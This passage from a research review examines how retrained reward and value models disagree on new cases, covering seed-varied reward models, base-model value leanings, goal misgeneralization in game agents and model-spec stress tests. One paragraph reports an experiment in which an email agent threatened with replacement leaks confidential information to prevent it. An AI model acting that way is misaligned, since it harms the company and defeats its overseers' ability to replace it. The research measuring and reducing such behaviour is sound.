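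We can also estimate the unanimity rule's coverage, the share of summary pairs on which it would give a verdict. With five reward models, one from each pretraining seed, 4 of the 10 possible pairings of models conflict when the models split four to one on a pair of summaries, and 6 conflict when they split three to two. For the pairings to conflict 22% of the time on average, the five models must split on between 37% and 55% of the summary pairs, so the rule's coverage would be between 45% and 63%. With five models from the same pretraining seed, it would be between about 72% and 81%. The rule would therefore often give a verdict, at least on everyday language model outputs like these.

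Larger reward models did not agree with each other more than smaller ones did. On TL;DR, models from different pretraining seeds disagreed on 19% of pairs at the smallest size and 22% at the other two. For models from the same pretraining seed, the rate rose from 10% at the smallest size to 14% at the largest. In D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments, copies of the larger network did disagree less, but those copies shared one pretrained network.

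### Training a language model against one reward model

Reinforcement learning can move a language model towards outputs that it would otherwise almost never produce, whereas best-of-$n$ selection can only return outputs that the model already writes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model on TL;DR with reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries that one reward model scored highly and penalizing movement away from the starting model.

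Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries for each post in a held-out set. They then measured how similarly two reward models ranked the five, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty was small. It was also substantially lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

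This result comes closest to testing the second proposition, because the reward models stay the same while their inputs move away from the training data. Part of the drop could come from the one reward model used in reinforcement learning, which exploits that model's particular mistakes. But if the averages cover all 25 models, that model appears in only 8% of the pairings, so the others must also disagree more with one another unless its own correlations fell sharply. Reinforcement learning could also lower the correlations by making the five summaries more alike, which would produce more near-ties. A rank correlation cannot distinguish disagreements over near-ties from disagreements over large differences in quality.

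Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train a language model. Both reward models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues, who describe this earlier experiment, think the gap may understate the problem because the two reward models shared their pretraining data.

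None of these comparisons shows which reward model was right. For that, Eisenstein and colleagues relied on automatic judges, namely a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a language model that they prompted to compare outputs. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance. No person compared the new outputs, so the experiment tells us much more about coverage than about precision. (The ensembles that they built from these models also shared some errors.)

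The experiment is nearly three years old, and its largest reward models were much smaller than the one in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Repeating the whole design at that scale would require pretraining five very large language models that differ only in their seed.

### Ten reward heads on one Gemma model

Retraining only the last part of a reward model takes less compute than retraining all of it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten independently trained reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, but the ten share almost all their parameters. Banerjee and colleagues first trained a single reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze its language model and attached nine more heads, which are linear layers that turn the model's internal representation of a response into a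 score. Finally, they trained the ten heads on half a pass through the same data. Only 20,480 parameters could change at this stage.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) gives figures for the ten heads on four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. Scores run from 1 to 20. The table shows the typical variation among the ten heads as a standard deviation, calculated from the paper's median variances.

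| Part of RewardBench | Score of the better response | Gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Chat Hard | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the variation in scores is harmless because it shifts both responses' scores equally. The gap between the two scores varies less, and on Reasoning it hardly varies.

Whether the heads reverse a ranking depends on the average gap as well as this variation. Suppose the gaps for one pair follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the average gap is 3 points, fewer than 1% of heads would prefer the worse response, but if it is 1 point, about 20% would. Without the average gaps, we can't calculate from these figures how often the heads conflict. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* concludes that the heads differ in the preferences they have learned. This is true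 to some extent for Chat but barely for Reasoning.

The design also restricts what the heads can disagree about. They all use the same internal representation, so if the frozen language model represents two responses alike, every head must score them alike. Fitting a linear head to a fixed representation is also a logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution. The ten heads would probably move closer together with longer training, so part of their disagreement may come from stopping early. Even varying the fine-tuning seed in the T5 experiment allowed more variety, because Eisenstein and colleagues retrained the whole network.

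*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on collecting preference data, reports training a reward model with five different seeds, and then five more times with the same seed to measure variation from the computing system. On *RewardBench 2*, one of the scores varied by 0.072 across the different seeds. The paper concludes that the model's ability to separate subtly different responses is highly sensitive to its random starting point. Because this finding is about accuracy, it does not show how often the retrained models disagree with each other.

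### Scoring single words

Developers normally build a reward model on an existing language model, called its base model, instead of pretraining a new one. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of base model affects a reward model's values. They mainly compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with ones based on Google's Gemma.

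Their method, exhaustive token search, finds the one-token answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a language model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The researcher picks a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", submits every token in the vocabulary as a complete response, and ranks the tokens by the reward model's scores. The results therefore don't depend on which responses a language model happens to write.

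To turn these rankings into a measure of values, Christian and colleagues used dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One lists agency words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers first examined ten released reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. To save computing, they scored only the dictionary's nouns as responses to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

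When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing. The two groups' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), so the groups overlap heavily. For two bell curves that far apart, a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% or 62% of the time, compared with 50% for identical groups.

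The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring tokens. On average, the top ten for a Gemma-based model contained five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for a Llama-based model contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. Llama-based models scored words about authority and fairness higher as the best thing, while Gemma-based models scored words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. A model that scores a word higher as both the best and the worst thing may just favour the word, which is not evidence of a value. The findings on agency, communion and care are more convincing because those differences reversed.

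These ten models came from several developers, who used different data and methods, so the comparison alone can't show that the base model causes the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, directly. They calculated how probable each of 82 nouns was as an answer, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

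They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities therefore gives the reward, up to a scale and a constant. Applied to Gemma and Llama, the same calculation gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

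The plain ratio is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weight it. If a token has probability $p$ in Gemma and $q$ in Llama, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

For example, a junk token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a log ratio of 13.8 but a weighted score of only 0.000007. A word with a probability of 1% in one model and 50% in the other has a log ratio of 3.9 but a weighted score of about 1.

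Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The difference generally grew with model size, but part of that growth might only reflect larger models putting more probability on a single answer, which would increase the weights.

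### The same preferences on different base models

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 3B and one from that of Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair had the same preference data and the same settings, including two passes through the data and the Bradley-Terry formula. One pair learned from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, and the others from samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from another dataset, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of each model and ranked its full vocabulary.

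On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings of agency and communion words stabilised about a third of the way through training, and further training did not close the gap. The 0.40 to 0.43 effect size comes from the ten released models and does not measure this gap.

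The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Every model made two passes through its data, so larger samples also meant more training steps. The stable gap in the Skywork run suggests that extra steps on the same data would not have been enough.

Even training on 100,000 preferences did not always eliminate the differences between reward models built on different base models. In an exploratory test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and these favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. On Skywork, their distance from the other models did not shrink and may have grown, and it persisted at the largest sample size.

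Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of a reward model that Yang and colleagues released in 2024 after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Yang and colleagues' method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues note that establishing this would take more targeted experiments.

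*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives further evidence that the method matters. It compares two types of reward model that can share data, loss function and base model. One adds a linear head to the language model, and the other computes its score from the language model's own probabilities. The second type relies more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalises worse. It often does worse on familiar data too, so a developer could detect some of the difference by comparing held-out accuracy, which does not distinguish models in the same Rashomon set.

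### What a seed changes and what a base model adds

When two models are trained by the same procedure and differ only in their random seed, any disagreement between them comes from underspecification. The T5 models pretrained with different seeds come close to this, although each also saw a different sample of the same text.

Llama and Gemma differ in many more ways, including pretraining text, network design and vocabulary, and the two models in the controlled test also differed in size. Their developers had already trained them to follow instructions, using data that expressed some of the developers' own preferences, so the two reward models had identical preference data only in the last stage of training. But the versions with only pretraining already showed the same leaning, so instruction training can't be its only source.

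Christian and colleagues argue that their finding goes beyond ordinary multiplicity because the effect of a base model is systematic, whereas differences between seeds are idiosyncratic. The base model's effect has the same direction across versions and sizes, and it survives further training on preferences. A developer can therefore anticipate that a Gemma-based reward model will lean towards communion, but can't anticipate the effect of a particular seed.

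A systematic difference can still be a case of multiplicity. If a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model match the human choices equally well, both belong to the Rashomon set of any class that includes them, regardless of why they differ. The base model then determines what the preference data do not. Calling this difference underspecification extends the term beyond its usual meaning, because the two models come from procedures with different inputs.

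The evidence for equal fit is also weaker here than in the T5 experiment. Christian and colleagues cite similar performance on RewardBench, where the ten released models ranked between 3rd and 40th in September 2025. For the models they trained, they report word rankings but not held-out accuracy. If one model in a pair fitted the preferences less well, some of the gap could come from incomplete learning. For Llama and Gemma, the gap narrowed with more data, which fits that explanation. The persistent Qwen gap looks more like the untested feature in the theoretical example, where more comparisons of the same kind left the models as far apart as before.

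Christian and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed, so they can't compare the size of the gap between base models with the gap between seeds. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the Llama–Gemma difference, because its direction was consistent across several datasets and sizes. Comparing the two gaps would require training with several seeds for each base model and having all the reward models score the same familiar and novel pairs.

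Some researchers have varied seeds and base models together in this way for language models, though not for reward models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers three language models, five training recipes and three seeds, and finds that changing the seed can change a model's answers even with the same training data. How much the seed matters depends partly on the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) finds that the strength of a language model's cognitive biases varies moderately across three seeds, but that averaging over the seeds reveals a stable pattern. This is consistent with Christian and colleagues' distinction, since averaging would remove idiosyncratic differences and leave whatever the base model contributes.

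In the T5 experiment, changing the pretraining seed produced more conflicts between reward models than changing the fine-tuning seed alone. This suggests that pretraining matters even when the models come from the same company and were trained on the same source of text. Fine-tuning on the same preferences did not erase the differences between the pretrained models.

Using a mix of existing base models is a much cheaper way to get diverse candidates than pretraining new ones, and it may also prevent some shared errors. But it can add disagreements that have little to do with safety. For example, "Freedom" and "Love" are both reasonable answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a unanimity rule that could not rank them would lose very little. One-word answers also leave out most of what a reward model has to judge, such as whether a long plan is honest or dangerous. Christian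 and colleagues point to earlier work in which searches for high-scoring multi-token answers found similar patterns, but they call this evidence preliminary. Their results show that the choice of base model can change how a reward model ranks good things, but they don't measure how often reward models on different bases disagree about whether an unfamiliar action is harmful.

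## Experiments with training data built to allow two goals

In the reward-model experiments, nobody knew beforehand which questions the human preferences had left open. Other researchers create the ambiguity on purpose by choosing two goals that call for the same behaviour throughout training. They then test the trained system on cases where the goals conflict. Because they know which goal they intended, they can check whether retrained systems agree with each other and whether those systems agree on the right answer.

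The systems in these experiments are mostly agents (programs that choose actions) and language models. Unlike reward models, they don't score options explicitly, but their choices indicate which goal they have learned.

### A coin that always lies at the end

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

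The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Going right appears to have been easier to learn than finding the coin.

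The failure became much rarer when the coin's position was random in 2% of the 100,000 training levels, and rarer still when that share was larger.

These agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic is a value model because it scores how good situations are. On 950 images from different stages of levels, it scored the end of the level far above anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Several such critics would all rank the empty end of a level above a coin halfway along it.

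The actor and the critic had also learned slightly different goals. When the team made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic's score was highest just before the wall. In ordinary levels, "go right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same place, so this disagreement could not show up until the team changed the wall.

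### Widening the range of coin positions

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they were collecting it only when they happened to run into it. In a similar check, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted their agents slightly.

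Shah and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. These agents collected the coin wherever it lay, even in parts of the level where it had never been in training. The training data therefore had to include cases that separated the two goals, but did not have to cover the new positions. Similarly, in the earlier theoretical example, one exact score for an option with a non-zero third feature would have determined the weight $t$.

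The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could be. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there.

The two goals also don't have to fit the training data exactly equally well. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is usually sensible then. Agents trained on 25-step games and tested on 200-step games kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step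 games.

The short games contained evidence of the intended goal, since shields never earned points. But an agent that overvalued shields lost little in 25 steps, so it could still belong to a Rashomon set with a small tolerance.

### An agent that builds both hypotheses

If the training data fit two goals, a system could try to work out both and ask which one its designers meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested this with ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It works in five steps:

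1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and learns which situations earn a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It gets no information about rewards in these levels.
3. The algorithm compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. One rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards reaching the coin.
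4. A person looks at one high-scoring image for each function and picks the image that shows the intended goal.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this agent with three others on levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
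| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the function | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% may not indicate partial success, because the coin often lies on the way and a policy that ignores it does almost as well. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 points may come just from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

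The full ACE agent scored 12.57 points higher than the standard one. About half of that gain came from exploring the new levels and maximising the average of the two functions, without any human choice. The other half came from the person's choice between the two images, a single bit of information. The new levels gave no information about which goal was right, but they had the coin and the end of the level in different places, so the algorithm could build two functions with different outputs.

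Averaging helped because an agent can often achieve both goals. A route that visits both the coin and the end scores 1 under each function, while a route that visits only the end scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The unanimity rule would rank the combined route above standing still, but not above going only to the end, because the first function scores those two routes equally. If the agent could have achieved only one of the goals, either choice would have averaged 0.5, and averaging would not have favored either.

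ACE relied on more than the one bit of feedback. It could explore the unfamiliar levels before anything depended on its choices, and failing a video game level did no harm. An agent facing a single irreversible decision may not be able to explore first. The 50 levels could also reveal an ambiguity only if they separated the possible goals. The end of the level and the wall still coincided in them, so the function that rewards going right could have been rewarding the agent for reaching either one. The person also recognised the intended goal at a glance, which is much harder when the candidates differ over a novel question of value.

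The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated it on only one game, so outsiders can't easily check how it found the right pair of hypotheses. They also describe a published method with a similar aim, DivDis, which trains one network with several heads and penalises the heads for making related predictions on unlabelled data. Unlike retraining with new seeds, such methods are designed to find models that fit the training data but disagree elsewhere.

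### Identical demonstrations, different values

Language models learn from a large amount of text before they see any demonstrations of how to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether that earlier text can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

Researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of documents about how the model should behave. Both sets endorsed the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those preferences.

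On average over four seeds, the first copy preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had seen the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations contributed to the effect. The conversations also fit a third possibility, that the assistant has views only about cheese.

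Li and colleagues used the same method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. Documents and demonstrations together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced it to 48%. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the documents and to 14% without them. With far more demonstrations, the gap for Qwen3-32B almost disappeared, so the documents mattered most when demonstrations were scarce.

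### The effect of a few conflicting examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how firmly such documents settle the choice between two goals. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that selects crews by their qualifications and how little they have worked recently, and never mentions cost.

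The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. This training used 190 million tokens per copy. Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 demonstrations in which the two goals select the same crew. In a second version, the team replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones in which the goals conflict and the clerk follows the goal that copy's documents had not taught. The table shows how often each copy followed the goal in its documents when the goals conflicted.

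| Goal in the documents | Only ambiguous demonstrations | 2% conflicting demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

Trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, the two copies behaved in opposite ways. The first departed from the charter in 10% of these cases and the second departed from profit in 8%, so they could have chosen the same crew in at most 18%. A unanimity rule applied to these two copies would rarely have determined which crew to send.

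A few conflicting examples probably had such a large effect because only they distinguished the goals. A model that always followed the charter would get the 98% of demonstrations that were ambiguous right and the other 2% wrong. It would belong to a Rashomon set with a tolerance of 3%, but not one with a tolerance of 1%. Training could remove the remaining 2% error only by changing how the model handles conflicts. On this account, the documents influenced which goal the model learned when both goals fit the demonstrations equally well, and they lost most of that influence once one goal fit better. The randomly placed coins in 2% of CoinRun levels may have worked the same way, though those levels favored the goal the designers wanted.

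Before the conflicting examples, price made little difference to whether the charter-trained copy followed the charter. Afterwards, the copy followed it less as the charter's choice of crew became more expensive. It had learned something closer to a trade-off between the two goals than a switch from one to the other.

Asking the models about their goals did not reveal the change. In ordinary conversation, the copy that followed the charter 90% of the time endorsed it about as often as the copy that followed it 13% of the time.

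Baines and colleagues also tested whether models learn a narrow or a general version of a goal. The demonstrations always followed the seven-clause charter but required only five of its clauses, so they fitted both "follow these five clauses" and "follow the whole charter". Training on the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. In a similar test with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as training on the demonstrations went on.

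The training method can also determine which goal a model learns. On another Gemma model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when the model learned from ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8% when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning agreed with one another, all preferring the cheapest crew by a small majority, even though nothing in the task favoured profit over the charter.

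Most of these results come from one seed per condition in a simple fictional setting, although the reversal appeared in three models and with different numbers of documents. Earlier documents may also have less influence in commercial systems. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes tests on a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Documents about misbehaving AI systems made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

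### When retraining reveals the other goal

Training often produces the same goal each time. All the evidence from retrained CoinRun agents suggests that they learn to go right. *Deep Value Benchmark* gives language models examples that tie a deep value to a superficial preference, as in the earlier case of answers that are always both honest and polite, and then tests them on cases that separate the two. The nine widely used models it covers generalised the superficial preference, and larger models were not reliably better.

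Retraining sometimes reveals a second goal, but whether it does can depend on the test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze so that training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which also determined the training mazes.

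Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. This is probably because the agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and which one it learns is arbitrary. This difference between agents was mostly not visible until they were tested with a green line.

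Some alternatives are too rare for ordinary retraining to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such an agent turns up once in 512 runs, a designer who trains ten candidates has about a 2% chance of including one, and would need about 355 candidates for an even chance. (A single case gives only a rough idea of the true rate.)

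Models can behave identically in a familiar environment and still work differently inside. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained agents with different seeds to imitate the same expert. They used formal verification, which checks every situation an agent can reach, to select agents that behaved identically. These agents still relied on different input features, and combinations of them performed better in changed environments than single agents did.

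When ten retrained value models agree on a novel case, the data may determine the answer, or the training method may favour one of several answers that fit the data. In the second case, the models may share an error, as the tank networks did. More retraining is a poor way to distinguish these explanations. It is better to search for a model that fits the data equally well but disagrees, as ACE did, or to add a few training examples that separate the suspected goals and see whether the models' answer changes. Both checks require some cases, labelled or not, in which the goals imply different answers.

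## Observation of released models that judge values

A designer who wants a varied set of value models could collect models that companies have already released. These may not belong to the same Rashomon set, so they may disagree for many reasons besides underspecification. Observing them still shows how often real models disagree about values, and the cases where they disagree give some evidence about why.

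### Twelve language models on forced choices

The largest study of this kind, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), compared twelve language models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. As with the agents in the previous section, the only evidence of which value a model puts first is its answers.

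Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. For each request, they also generated versions in which the user leans strongly towards one of the two values. The analysis covers more than 300,000 requests.

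To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each request, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. An automated step then matched each model's answer to a point on the scale. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement on a request is the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

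Zhang and colleagues count a $D$ of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A $D$ that high requires at least two models to be 3 or more points apart. Six models at 1 and six at 4 give exactly 1.5. One outlying model usually isn't enough; for example, eleven models at 3 and one at 6 give only 0.83.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, or about 73%. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000, or about 23%. These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be hard. The requests are not especially novel. One is to write a punchy paragraph for a board meeting, which is everyday office work but difficult here because two reasonable values conflict. The study therefore doesn't test whether models agree on familiar cases and disagree on novel ones.

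### Five models trained to follow one document

OpenAI publishes a model spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the spec, using Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and flagged an answer if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

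| Requests | No answer flagged | Some answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much the five models disagreed, the share for which all five answers were flagged rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest. They argue that at least one answer should be more likely to comply when the answers vary, so if all five fail, the document is probably at fault. In one example, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Answering breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

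The judges agreed only moderately. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the share at the highest level of disagreement is 49.4% instead of 9.7%. Requests that divide the models may also be more sensitive in general, which would make every answer more likely to break some rule even if the rules were consistent.

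Contradictions that no answer can satisfy explain only a small part of the disagreement when the judges' majority vote decides whether an answer passes. On 77% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, the judges passed some answers and flagged others, so at least one model had found an acceptable answer. On another 18%, all five answers passed although they differed widely, which suggests that the document left room for choice. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe.

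The five models could also agree and still break the document's rules. They all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the document tells models to present any point of view on request. Many people would defend the refusal, but it is a shared error if the document is the standard.

### Ten reward models and a public ranking

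Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, surveyed the ten released reward models that they later compared by base model. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. All the rankings were positively correlated, but to very different degrees.

The researchers compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, such as a bike lane or sliced bread. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The ten reward models scored these items as answers to a similar question. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while the others' top choices included "Compassion", "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

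The average rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two models therefore disagreed on about 22% of pairs, and a model disagreed with the visitors on about 36%. Even if the disagreements between models fell on as few pairs as possible, all ten models could agree on at most about 60% of pairs, so a unanimity rule could not decide the rest.

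Agreement between two of these models was weak evidence of agreement with people. We can calculate from the average correlations that two models both reversed the visitors' order on about 24% of pairs. When two models ordered a pair the same way, they matched the visitors about 69% of the time, compared with 64% or 65% for a single model. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it about 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, which would teach many reward models the same error.

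The visitors' ranking is not a measure of truth. The visitors were not a representative sample, and unlike the reward models, they saw pictures and could ask for context. Still, the models matched the visitors better on the 100 items that the visitors ranked highest (a correlation of 0.19) than on the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). The weaker match on the lowest-ranked items matters for the unanimity rule, whose most valuable use may be to exclude disasters. The visitors put the Holocaust last, while most of the models placed it substantially higher. The wording of the question probably contributed, because when the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, the models distinguished more finely among negative words.

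### Shared opinions in reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models favour. She had each of seven released models score every possible answer to survey questions on politics, science and personal life. She then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match.

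On a second dataset, from a project that collected feedback on language models from people in many countries, the models' similarity to the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. This range may exaggerate how much the models' opinions differ, because the conversion from scores to percentages depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A model whose scores are close together gives every answer nearly the same percentage, which can resemble a divided public even if the model has learned nothing about the public's opinions.

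The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups was 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much lower for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The seven models shared many leanings, which we would not expect if they differed mainly because each had learned from a different part of the public. A unanimity rule would pass those shared leanings on.

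### Disagreement that comes from the test

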